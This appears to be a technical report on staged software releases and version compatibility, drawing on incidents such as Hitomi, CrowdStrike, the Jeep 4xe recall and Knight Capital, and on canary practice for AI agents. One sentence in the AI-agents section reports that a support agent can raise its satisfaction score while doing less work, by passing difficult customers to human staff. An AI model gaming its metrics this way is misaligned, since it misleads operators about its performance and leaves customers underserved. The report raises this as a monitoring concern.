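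The Japanese space agency, JAXA, investigated the 2016 loss of its X-ray astronomy satellite Hitomi in the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016). Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* explains that the control system started a real spin by trying to correct one that didn't exist. The satellite went into safe mode and fired its thrusters to steady itself. Controllers had changed the thruster settings on 28 February to account for the shift in the satellite's mass after it extended part of its structure. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that a bad setting made the thrusters speed up the spin. Hitomi broke apart on 26 March, according to Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory*.

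A wrong value went unnoticed for four weeks on Hitomi and five months on Mars Global Surveyor, until an emergency brought it into use. Checking that a spacecraft still works normally after an update won't find such a fault. Forcing the ground twin into safe mode with the new values is more likely to reveal it. Scientific American reports that a simulator test could have caught Hitomi's bad settings, but JAXA had no check that anybody had run one.

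### Weekly updates on Starlink

SpaceX can take more risks with each Starlink satellite because a customer usually has several in view. The constellation had more than 9,600 satellites in early 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In Via Satellite's *SpaceX Software Lead Reveals Starlink Details in Reddit AMA*, Matt Monson, SpaceX's director of Starlink software, compared the satellites to servers in a data centre. That was in June 2020, when there were a few hundred. Engineers put a test build on a small subset of satellites and compare its performance with the rest of the fleet. If they find a problem during the wider rollout, they can pause it and roll back.

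Monson said SpaceX updated all the satellites about once a week, with smaller test deployments in between. Another SpaceX engineer gave the same weekly target in May 2021, according to Tesmanian's *SpaceX Engineers Share They Introduce System Upgrades To The Starlink Network*. The constellation had about 1,677 satellites then, so the schedule may have changed since. Stack Overflow's interview with two Starlink software leads describes a release to a few satellites followed by an "exponential rollout" to the others. None of these accounts gives the group sizes or the wait between groups.

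New satellites add version skew from the day they arrive. Monson said that by the time SpaceX launches a batch of satellites, their software is usually older than the build already running in orbit. The hardware also changes from one launch to the next, so a small test group may not include every type of satellite.

SpaceX is strictest about the functions that a satellite needs to survive and receive a repair: commanding, software updates, and power and hardware safety. Monson described many unforeseen failures in which the satellite kept itself safe until engineers could send new software. If a satellite receives nothing from the ground for a long time, it turns to increase its drag, so the thin upper atmosphere gradually pulls it down.

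Some hardware faults still need a software remedy. In a July report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) listed four satellites that had failed between March and June, all with suspected hardware faults. The company removed the sensitive components from future designs, but that does not help satellites already in orbit. In response to one of the failures, that of STARLINK-34343 on 29 March, it also released software updates to reduce the chance of a repeat.

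### The outage of July 2025

Starlink runs software on its satellites, in its ground services and on customers' terminals. In 2020 SpaceX updated the ground services at least a couple of times a week, and Starlink's support page says terminals typically receive new software every two weeks. A fault in any of these can interrupt the service, so an outage doesn't necessarily mean a satellite update has failed.

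On 24 July 2025, Starlink users around the world lost their connections for about two and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) attributes the outage to the control plane, the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and routes their traffic. Service failed everywhere at once, which makes scattered hardware faults unlikely. Each satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes, so a few broken ones would have caused interruptions that moved from region to region. However, a bad software release running on every satellite could have caused much the same pattern as a control plane failure.

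SpaceX's statements suggest that the problem started in its ground systems. Its vice president of engineering blamed the failure of internal software services that run the core network. ISPreview (2025) reported that a message to resellers blamed a software upgrade on "ground-based compute clusters" and an unusual combination of factors during the procedure.

Starlink recovered in less time than many low-orbit satellites wait for their next contact, which averages four to six hours with four to six passes a day. But its more than 6 million customers at the time all depended on the same control software. Trying a new build on a few satellites first does not protect against a fault in the software that directs all of them.

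## Releasing an update in stages

A staged release can limit the harm from a faulty update, but a small canary group may never run into a rare fault. Copies still waiting for the update also keep whatever problem it would fix.

### The steps of a staged release

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, treats a staged release as an experiment. The operator compares a canary group, which has the new version, with a control group on the old one while both do real work. A release goes roughly like this:

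1. The operator freezes the new version and writes down what it will measure, how much worse each measure may get, how long each stage will last and who can stop the release.
2. It picks a canary group and a control group at random from the same part of the fleet.
3. It installs the update on the canary group and waits.
4. It compares the two groups over the same period.
5. If the canary group is clearly doing worse, the operator stops the release and repairs those copies. If the result is unclear, it holds the release at its present size and collects more data. If the canary group is doing about as well as the control group, it widens the release to a larger share of the fleet and goes back to step 3.
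6. The release ends once every copy has confirmed that it runs the new version.

Engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber automated most of this. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, give an example that takes five days:

| Day | New version | Control group | Old version, outside the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
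| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The canary and control groups stay the same size to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which combined totals give a misleading comparison. If the canary group grew on a day with many errors and the control group didn't, more of the new version's results would come from that day. Its overall error rate would then be higher than the control group's, even if the two groups had the same error rate each day.

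A fixed timetable like this is easy to understand, but it widens the release whether or not the operator has learned enough. Zhao and colleagues also describe a schedule that widens the release only when there is enough data to detect a fault of a chosen size, and another that uses an estimate of the likely harm to widen it as fast as the operator's tolerance for risk allows.

The operator also needs separate figures for each version. Google gives the example of a release that fails 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which may look like normal variation. Comparing the service before and after the update isn't a good substitute, because results can differ between a Sunday and a Monday even if nobody changes the software.

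### How many copies it takes to reveal a fault

Suppose a fault strikes each updated copy with probability p during a stage, independently of the others. The chance that n copies all escape it is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one reveals it is:

1 − (1−p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the operator needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p). When p is small, n is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1−p) is about −p.

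To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that strikes one copy in 1,000, an operator must run the update on 2,995 copies. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars, so Waymo would have needed almost the whole fleet. A 1% canary group in a fleet of that size has 31 cars and would reveal the fault about 3% of the time.

Waiting longer can make up for a small group. If the chance is one in 1,000 per car per day, the operator needs 2,995 car-days of evidence, which 31 cars provide in 97 days.

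| Canary group | Cars | Chance of seeing the fault in a day | In a week | Days needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 3% | 20% | 97 |
| 5% | 153 | 14% | 66% | 20 |
| 10% | 307 | 26% | 88% | 10 |
| 50% | 1,534 | 78% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 100% | 3,067 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

This only works if each car has a new chance of encountering the fault every day. If the fault affects only the one car in 1,000 with an unusual sensor, 31 cars without it can drive for a year and reveal nothing. A canary group that works only at night will encounter few school buses. Volunteers are often unrepresentative too, since people who sign up for early software may have newer devices than everyone else.

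The calculation doesn't work for delayed faults, even if the group is large and representative. If a program slowly uses up a computer's memory and crashes after 30 days, no copy will crash during a one-week stage. The bad settings on Mars Global Surveyor had no effect for five months.

The formula also assumes that the operator notices the fault the first time it happens. If people report only one case in ten, the operator needs ten times as many car-days, or about 30,000 in this example.

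Detecting a fault is harder still when the old version sometimes fails in the same way. If the old version has one incident per 1,000 car-days and the new one has two, a single incident in the canary group is weak evidence that the new version is worse. The operator needs about 18,500 car-days in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A group of 31 cars would take more than a year and a half to collect them.

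Small canary groups work well for catching common, obvious faults. Google recommends checking for clear signs such as crashes and failed requests in the first stage, and leaving subtler measures for later stages with more copies.

### Deciding when to stop

An operator wants to stop a bad update as soon as the results show a problem, but checking them repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once. Five evenly spaced checks on a growing set of data raise it to about 14%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains that engineers at Netflix kept checking their canary tests repeatedly because they wanted to catch faults early.

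Netflix used a sequential test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set limit no matter how often engineers check the results. It does this by requiring stronger evidence than a one-time test. Engineers can therefore check after every new observation and stop as soon as the test detects a difference.

A test like this could run forever if the new version is fine. Lindon and colleagues therefore added a rule that ends the test once the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that any remaining difference between the versions is too small to matter. The engineers choose what counts as too small, which determines the largest number of observations they might need. The rule lets them widen a release because they have evidence that it is about as good as the old one, rather than simply because nothing has gone wrong yet in a small group.

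Averages are a poor basis for either decision. Netflix measures how long a film takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version could make most films start slightly faster and a few start extremely slowly, leaving the average unchanged. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution, so their test can detect when the worst delays become more common. Rare failures matter even more for a robotaxi, because a slightly smoother ride for most passengers does not make up for one collision.

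Tests can also raise too many false alarms when they treat repeated observations of the same user as independent. Zhao and colleagues found this problem in Uber's test, because one person's sessions resemble each other. A car that drives similar routes every day probably also produces similar data, so seven days of driving from one car may provide less information than one day from each of seven cars.

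Adding more measures also makes false alarms more likely. With 12 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Google suggests choosing the few measures that best reflect problems users would notice, and no more than about a dozen. It also advises running only one canary at a time, which limits how long each can last. The makers of some popular agent harnesses ship more than two releases a day, so they would have less than 12 hours for each canary.

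### The Jeep Wrangler 4xe update

On 10 October 2025, some owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids installed an over-the-air update and then lost power while driving. Jeep's manufacturer, FCA US, described the fault to the regulator NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The update could disrupt communication between the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks, and the processor that controls the hybrid system. That processor could then reset on the road, and the driver would get no warning. The recall covers 24,238 vehicles.

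The company learned of the problem quickly. A Jeep representative warned owners on an internet forum on 11 October not to install the update, according to WardsAuto. Jeep soon withdrew the update, but many cars already had it. On 14 October NHTSA told FCA US that it had received more than 200 complaints, and the company opened a safety investigation the same day. On 16 October the company decided that the cars had a safety defect, though it knew of no crashes or injuries.

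A small first stage would probably have caught this fault. NHTSA received 200 complaints from the owners of 24,238 vehicles, a rate of about 0.8%. If FCA US had first updated 1% of the vehicles, or 242, and their owners had complained at the same rate, there would have been about an 87% chance of at least one complaint within those four days. This estimate is rough because some owners may have complained only after reading about other people's breakdowns. But FCA US also had more direct evidence in 111 customer-assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records, all from 10 to 14 October.

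The choice of measure would have mattered too. By 15 October FCA US had received no warranty claims about the fault. Claims usually arrive after a garage has worked on the car, so a company that watched only claims would have seen no sign of the fault and sent the update to more cars.

FCA US stopped the power losses with what it calls an "update to the backend policy", apparently a change to its own systems that manage the cars. Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, describes the fix as rolling back the update, which came too late for owners who had already had their cars towed. Hurd also notes that the update hadn't fixed anything critical. Jeep would have lost little by first trying it on a few hundred cars for a week. Instead, on 23 October, FCA US told dealers to stop selling the recalled vehicles and said it was still working on the final remedy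 (*New Safety Recall Advanced Communication*, 2025).

### CrowdStrike's content file

CrowdStrike, a security company, makes the Falcon sensor, software that watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. The company released the sensor's code in stages, but not the files that told the sensor what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to keep some of their computers one or two versions behind.

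These precautions didn't apply to "Rapid Response Content", files of attack patterns that CrowdStrike sent out separately and more quickly. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it released a file that made Windows computers crash, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Customers that had deliberately stayed a version behind still received the file, and their computers could crash if they were running version 7.11 or later.

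CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the sensor since February. Version 7.11 introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four patterns of this type used a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the new patterns in July did need it, and the sensor read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also built to expect 21 values.

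A canary test of the file in July would almost certainly have found this fault. Even if the file had crashed only half of the computers that loaded it, a test on ten computers would have had a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault. A canary test of the sensor code in February couldn't have found it, because no pattern used the 21st field yet. Ten days after the release, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

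The file contained no program code, and CrowdStrike calls it configuration data. But it changed what existing code did, just as a new system prompt or setting can change what an AI agent does. An operator that releases only its code in stages will miss faults like this, which appear when code that has seemed fine for months runs with new settings. Google reports that releases of code or configuration trigger most of its incidents.

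CrowdStrike has since started releasing its content files in stages. Each new pattern must pass a canary test and then goes to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can also decide when and where they receive the files.

### How operators release AI agents

Many AI agents run on a provider's servers, so operators usually stage a release by sending it a share of conversations or requests. Nubank, a Brazilian bank with more than 100 million users, gives a new version of its customer-support agent 1–5% of the traffic, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, recommends starting at 5–10%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the same range for prompt changes and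 suggests watching the result for 24 to 48 hours.

These small shares can provide a lot of evidence. If an agent handles 100,000 conversations a day, a 1% canary group includes 1,000 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. A robotaxi company with 31 canary cars would need 97 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one car in 1,000 each day.

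Before the canary stage, Nubank tests each candidate on real or simulated conversations and has other AI models score them. It launched ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, each at 1% of traffic. The variants that did better in the earlier tests generally did better with customers too, so Nubank can use these tests to drop weak candidates before any customer uses them.

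During the release, Nubank watches four measures:

- the share of customers who solve their problem without a human;
- how likely customers say they are to recommend the service, which the bank asks right after the conversation;
- the share of conversations that the agent passes to a person;
- the error rate.

Using only one of these would be risky. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score while doing less of the work, by handing difficult or frustrated customers to human staff.

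Satisfied customers can also have received wrong advice without knowing it yet. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls among the triggers for a rollback. If a new version starts issuing twice as many refunds, the operator can see this in the logs before anyone complains. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) uses five measures to decide whether to promote, hold or roll back a multi-agent system. In its case study, the best measure for identifying severe faults was "evidence coverage", which concerns the evidence behind the agents' answers.

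An agent's behaviour varies even without an update, so operators have to distinguish a real decline from chance, as *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) stresses. If the old version succeeds in 90% of conversations and the new one in 88%, detecting the drop with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 3,000 conversations with each version. A popular agent can collect these in an afternoon, but a company that deploys its own agent for a few dozen employees may never collect that many.

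Small losses can also accumulate over many releases. If an operator compares each version only with the last and accepts a loss of up to two points, ten releases that each lose one point will all pass, and the agent will be ten points worse. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a remedy for agents that suggest changes to themselves. A new version must clearly improve on the current one in at least one chosen respect. On every ability the operator wants to protect, it may not fall below a fixed older version by more than a limit set in advance. It must also pass mandatory checks, such as those on its permissions, and a high score elsewhere can't make up for failing one. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but has not tried the method on a working agent.

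AWS lists the belief that prompt changes are low-risk as a common mistake, because it leads teams to skip evaluation and staging. Adding one line to Claude Code's system prompt made the agent perform worse.

### When waiting is dangerous

During a staged release, some copies run without the update. While Waymo installed its school-bus repair in increments, cars that didn't have it yet could still drive past a stopped bus. Waiting is riskier if an update closes a security hole, because attackers can look for copies that haven't received it.

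The developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, faced this problem on 21 October 2026, when they released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws could let an attacker run malicious code on a server without logging in. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) collected reports from that day. Some administrators suggested settings that might reduce the risk in the meantime, but the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that only the update would work. Others took their sites offline until they could install it, according to Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

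Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that Amazon traced the first attempt to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after their release. A published fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported millions of attempts within about a day.

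Far fewer attacks seem to have succeeded. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* sums up the situation in late October. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. An operator that had allowed a week for its first canary stage would still have had most of its servers unprotected.

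Installing updates in a hurry carries its own risk. On 17 November 2026, a classified communications network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The agency described the work that caused the outage as scheduled routine maintenance. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed such problems to institutions, including the NSA, patching their systems. Clayton linked the NSA outage specifically to PHP patches, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

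The NSA outage was one of several major outages within a week. *NSA Down* (Skinner and Miller, 2026) also lists failures at Microsoft 365 and large banks, and a nationwide halt to flights, but reports no evidence that they had a common cause. Clayton attributes the NSA outage to patching, but that doesn't mean patching caused the others. Senator Mark Warner did see a general problem, saying that AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations feel pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once", on systems that can't handle the pace.

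A rough calculation can compare the two risks. In Uber's five-day example, the share of users without the update is 99% on the first day, then 95%, 80%, 50% and finally zero. This is equivalent to leaving the whole fleet exposed for 3.24 days. Suppose a security patch has a 1% chance of disabling every copy that installs it, that the first canary stage would reveal this, and that a disabled copy is as bad as a hacked one. Releasing the patch to everyone at once then disables 1% of the fleet on average, and staging reduces this to 0.01%. If attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched copies each day, staging also loses about 0.32% of the fleet to them, but it is still the better choice because its total expected loss is about 0.33%, compared with 1%.

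If attackers break into 1% a day, staging loses about 3.2%, and patching everything immediately is better. The two options lose the same amount at about 0.3% a day. Operators rarely know these numbers precisely, and a hacked bank server may be much worse than one that is down for an hour. But by this calculation, operators should shorten the stages as attacks become more likely.

Even a very short first stage is useful. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers as soon as the sensor used the new pattern, so a 15-minute test on a few dozen machines would probably have caught the fault. An operator can prepare an emergency schedule with stages of minutes or hours, which would catch faults like this one but could miss rarer or slower ones. Clayton also said that restarting systems can cause problems. Even when there is no time to test the patch, restarting a network in parts would keep some of it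 working if the restart failed.

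## When old and new versions must work together

An operator can offer an update to its whole fleet and still have copies on old versions years later. The old copies often share data or exchange messages with newer ones, and this can go wrong even if each version works correctly on its own.

### Why old versions stay in use

Some machines are off or out of contact when an update comes out. Some owners refuse updates because they fear losing work or don't want their agent to change. Business customers often pin a version, or ask the provider to keep serving it, because they have tested their own software with it. Other copies run on hardware that the maker no longer supports or that lacks the memory for the new version. A clear warning may persuade owners who keep putting off an update, but it won't help those whose devices can't run it.

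Makers also create lasting version differences on purpose. OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes four channels for its self-hosted agent: stable, extended-stable, beta and dev. The extended-stable channel trails the current release. It can show the owner a hint that a newer version exists but never installs one automatically. Two owners who follow the maker's instructions can therefore run different versions indefinitely.

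### How slowly self-hosted copies update

The best measurements are of Ollama, a program that runs AI models on people's own machines and can supply the model for a self-hosted agent. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the public internet for Ollama servers every day for a year and recorded their versions. On the last day, 13 February 2026, they found 16,059 servers running 182 different versions.

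Owners seem to install security fixes at a reasonable pace. When Ollama fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, 61% of the servers had a version older than the fix, and two months later 41% did. For a flaw that could expose access tokens, the share fell from 55% to 24% in seven months.

But hardly any of these servers had installed an update. Xu and colleagues tracked individual internet addresses for five flaws and found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the outdated servers had upgraded by the end of the year. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran a version without the fix. The overall share of outdated servers fell mainly because new servers arrived with newer software. Suppose 600 of 1,000 servers are outdated. If 300 of those shut down and 300 new ones start with the current version, the outdated share falls from 60% to 30% even though no server has upgraded.

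The true upgrade rate is probably higher than these figures suggest, because an owner who moves to an updated server at a new address counts as one departure and one arrival. People who leave a server open to the internet may also be less careful than other owners. Still, the most common version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024, one release before the fix for a flaw that lets attackers run their own code. The share of servers without that fix rose from 7.9% to 9.3% during the year.

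OpenClaw agents are harder to count. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on the public internet on 31 January 2026, and SecurityScorecard soon found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. For late March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070, while *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000. These figures can't support any claim about growth, because the two for late March differ by a factor of about eight.

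The versions are easier to estimate, because the agent's control panel displays its name, which changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) reports that 39.5% of panels in the February scan displayed Clawdbot, 38.5% Moltbot and 22.0% OpenClaw. At least 78% were therefore out of date, and some of the OpenClaw panels may have been too. The analysis disputes several of SecurityScorecard's security claims but accepts the version data as useful.

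The delay was only 11 days when SecurityScorecard published its results on 9 February. The maker had released fixes for three serious flaws on 29 January, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Estimates of the share of agents that were vulnerable range from 35.4% in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* to 63% in Infosecurity Magazine's article.

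Even a short delay in updating OpenClaw could matter. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. At that rate, a copy that skipped updates for a month would have fallen nearly 190 advisories behind, though many of these would not have affected every owner.

### Support windows and minimum versions

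A support window is the period during which a maker repairs a version and keeps other software compatible with it. If a maker releases a version every two weeks and supports each for six months, it must maintain about 13 versions at once. Makers can reduce this work by choosing a few versions for longer support. After a security audit in 2026, OpenClaw put its repairs into two release lines, the current release and an older one with long-term support, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

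A stricter option is a minimum-version rule, under which the service checks each copy's version when it connects and refuses those below the limit. The operator might first show a warning, then refuse new tasks, and finally refuse all work. Refused copies still have to be able to reach the update server, or the rule will block updates to the machines that most need them.

These rules work only if copies depend on something the maker controls. The maker of a fully self-hosted agent may have no server that can refuse requests. It could build an expiry date into each release, but then a working agent would stop if its maker went out of business. A minimum version also requires owners with unsupported hardware to buy a new device. To avoid this, a maker can keep a limited service for old copies, such as one that lets them read data but not change it.

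### A cache that old copies could not read

In Ostrow's talk, errors rise while an operator is installing a new version, and all the errors come from copies still on the old version. Old and new copies share a cache, a temporary store that saves them from fetching or computing the same data twice. The new copies write entries in a new format that the old copies can't parse, so an old copy reports an error when it reads one.

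An ordinary canary comparison would mislead here. The canary group was writing data that the control group couldn't read, so the control group would look broken while the canary group looked healthy. A rule that stops a release only if the canary group does worse would let this release continue.

In Ostrow's example, errors increased after the operator rolled back. The rollback had returned the new copies to the old version but left entries in the new format in the cache.

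To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a share s of the copies runs the new version, all copies read and write equally often, and all copies can read the old format but only new copies can read the new one. Then a share s of the cache entries has the new format, and old copies make 1−s of the reads, so s(1−s) of all reads fail. Right after a rollback, every copy runs the old version, so a share s of the reads fails. Failures continue until the new-format entries expire or the copies overwrite them.

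| Share of copies on the new version | Failed reads during the rollout | Failed reads right after a rollback | Failed reads if the rollout finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% | 90% | 0% |

Late in the rollout, going back to the old version is by far the worst choice unless the operator also empties the cache, which would slow the service for a while but stop the errors. A database is harder to handle because the operator can't simply throw away what the new version has written.

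### Testing compatibility with sets

Engineers can look for this kind of fault before a release by comparing schemas, which are formal descriptions of the data a program accepts. Write L(old) for the set of all records that the old schema accepts, and L(new) for the new one. A new writer is safe for an old reader if

L(new) ⊆ L(old)

This means the old schema accepts every record that the new one accepts. For an old writer and a new reader, the condition is reversed: L(old) ⊆ L(new).

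In one of Ostrow's examples, the old schema for a user record accepts any text as a name and any whole number as an age. The new schema requires a name of at least five characters and an age of at least 18.

| Record | Old schema | New schema |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, 34 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ann, 34 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Maria, 16 | Accepts | Rejects |

Old readers can handle everything that new copies write, so L(new) ⊆ L(old). The reverse is false because a new reader rejects Ann's record. Finishing the rollout won't fix this, because her record may stay in the database for years after the last old copy is gone.

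If old and new versions must be able to read each other's records, and each version uses one schema for both reading and writing, the two schemas must accept the same set of records, so that set can't change. Ostrow's solution is to separate the schemas for reading and writing. The writer should produce only the current format, while the reader should accept the formats of the last few writers. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the sets of records that three versions write, the third version's reader accepts W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ W₃. Every record includes its writer's version, so the reader knows which format to expect.

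This lets new copies read old data, but a reader from version 2 still can't handle a format that engineers invented for version 3. The usual way around this takes two releases:

1. The first release can read the new format but still writes the old one.
2. The operator waits until every copy that shares the data has this release.
3. The second release starts writing the new format.

With these steps, the old copies in Ostrow's example could have read the new cache entries, and a rollback to the first release would have been safe too. The wait in step 2 is hard to end if some owners never update, so makers have a practical reason to set a minimum version.

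Many developers take the simpler route of making every new field optional, so that a record without it is still valid. This is the recommended practice for almost all software libraries that store and send structured data, according to *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Ostrow objects that old fields pile up and the schema comes to allow records that make no sense. In the talk's example, a user profile with 16 optional fields allows 65,536 combinations of present and missing fields. The simple route works well for a single extra field, but someone has to remove old fields once no copy needs them.

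Ostrow also offers a free tool that tries to prove one set contains the other. If it can't, it searches for a counterexample. In one example, the old schema allows a percentage of up to 100 and the new one requires it to be below 100. Only the value 100 fails, so a handful of ordinary test records would probably miss the problem.

These checks are most useful for data that can outlive the program that wrote it, such as caches, queues, databases and long-running tasks. Ostrow suggests removing support for an old format once measurements show that nothing reads it any more. Those measurements can miss a device that has been off for months and still has records to send, so it makes sense to wait until the support window has closed as well.

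### How many pairs of versions to check

A fleet with k versions in use has k(k−1) ordered pairs to check, because version 1 reading data from version 2 differs from version 2 reading data from version 1. The maker with 13 supported versions has 156 pairs. The 182 versions of Ollama would make 32,942 pairs if all those servers had to work together.

Most of the risk may lie in a small share of the possible version pairs. Zhang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source distributed systems, including the database Cassandra and the message system Kafka. They counted only failures that need an upgrade to occur, not ordinary bugs in the new version. More than 80% could occur between consecutive versions, and another 9% between versions two steps apart. Thirteen versions form only 12 consecutive pairs, or 24 if engineers check both directions.

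This result may partly reflect how people upgrade, since few skip many versions at once and report what happens. An owner who switches on an agent after a year may skip many versions.

The failures were unusually severe. In 67% of cases, they affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. In 28% of cases, the whole system went down. Zhang and colleagues could tell when 112 of the failures were discovered, and 70 of those got past testing and came to light only after the release.

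| Cause | Share of the 123 failures |
|---|---|
| Old and new versions disagree about data or messages | 63% |
| The upgrade interferes with normal work | 33% |
| Wrong configuration | 3% |
| Incompatible software library | 2% |

In the largest group, 60% of the disagreements concerned stored data and 40% concerned messages between machines. About two thirds of all these disagreements were over format, and the rest were over meaning.

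Version stamps prevent many of these failures only if developers use them carefully. Kafka's developers once changed a data format but left its version number the same. Developers of the file system HDFS raised the format number of an old release from 19 to 31. Later versions treated any file with a number above 24 as compressed, so they couldn't read the old release's uncompressed file. Zhang and colleagues recommend linking each version number to an explicit list of features, so that software doesn't infer the features from the size of the number.

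In one failure from the second group, an HDFS program that was writing data waited 30 seconds for a machine to restart. That is normally enough, but an upgrade took longer, so the program permanently marked the machine as bad and stopped sending it copies of the data. Agents could fail in the same way. If one agent delegates a task to another and mistakes a slow upgrade for a crash, it may give the task to a third agent, and the second and third agents may both complete it.

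Testing for these failures needn't take many resources. None of the 123 needed more than three machines to reproduce, and close to 90% occurred every time under the right conditions. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that runs a system's existing tests across two versions, and found 20 new failures in four systems. They also compared data formats automatically and found more than 800 incompatibilities, and developers confirmed close to 300 of them. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool for finding incompatible data formats in storage systems.

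The study relied on public bug reports containing the word "upgrade", so it missed failures that people fixed by going back to the old version without reporting them. Companies' private systems may also fail differently.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

A format check would not have prevented Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012. The flag on its orders could be on or off in both versions, so L(old) and L(new) were equal and a schema check would have passed in both directions. Only the flag's meaning had changed, and the eighth server, which had missed the update, still treated it as an instruction to run the old trading function.

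The old function had worked safely because it counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counting to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. The function stayed on the servers for seven more years, although it could no longer stop when an order was complete.

Knight had installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July on a limited number of servers. The staging gave little protection, because the flag came into use only on 1 August, when the New York Stock Exchange started the programme for which Knight had written the code. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. The market didn't open until 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

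After the trading began, Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders with the flag were still arriving, so those servers started using the old function too. As in Ostrow's cache example, the rollback restored the old readers but didn't change the messages. Turning off the flag or disconnecting the servers would have been safer, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

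The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Giving the flag a new name could also have prevented it, because the eighth server would not have recognised the new flag and the old function would have stayed off.

### Tasks that outlive a release

A web request usually finishes in a second or two, so few are in progress when a server changes version. An agent may research a question for hours or wait weeks for someone's approval, and its operator may install several releases in that time.

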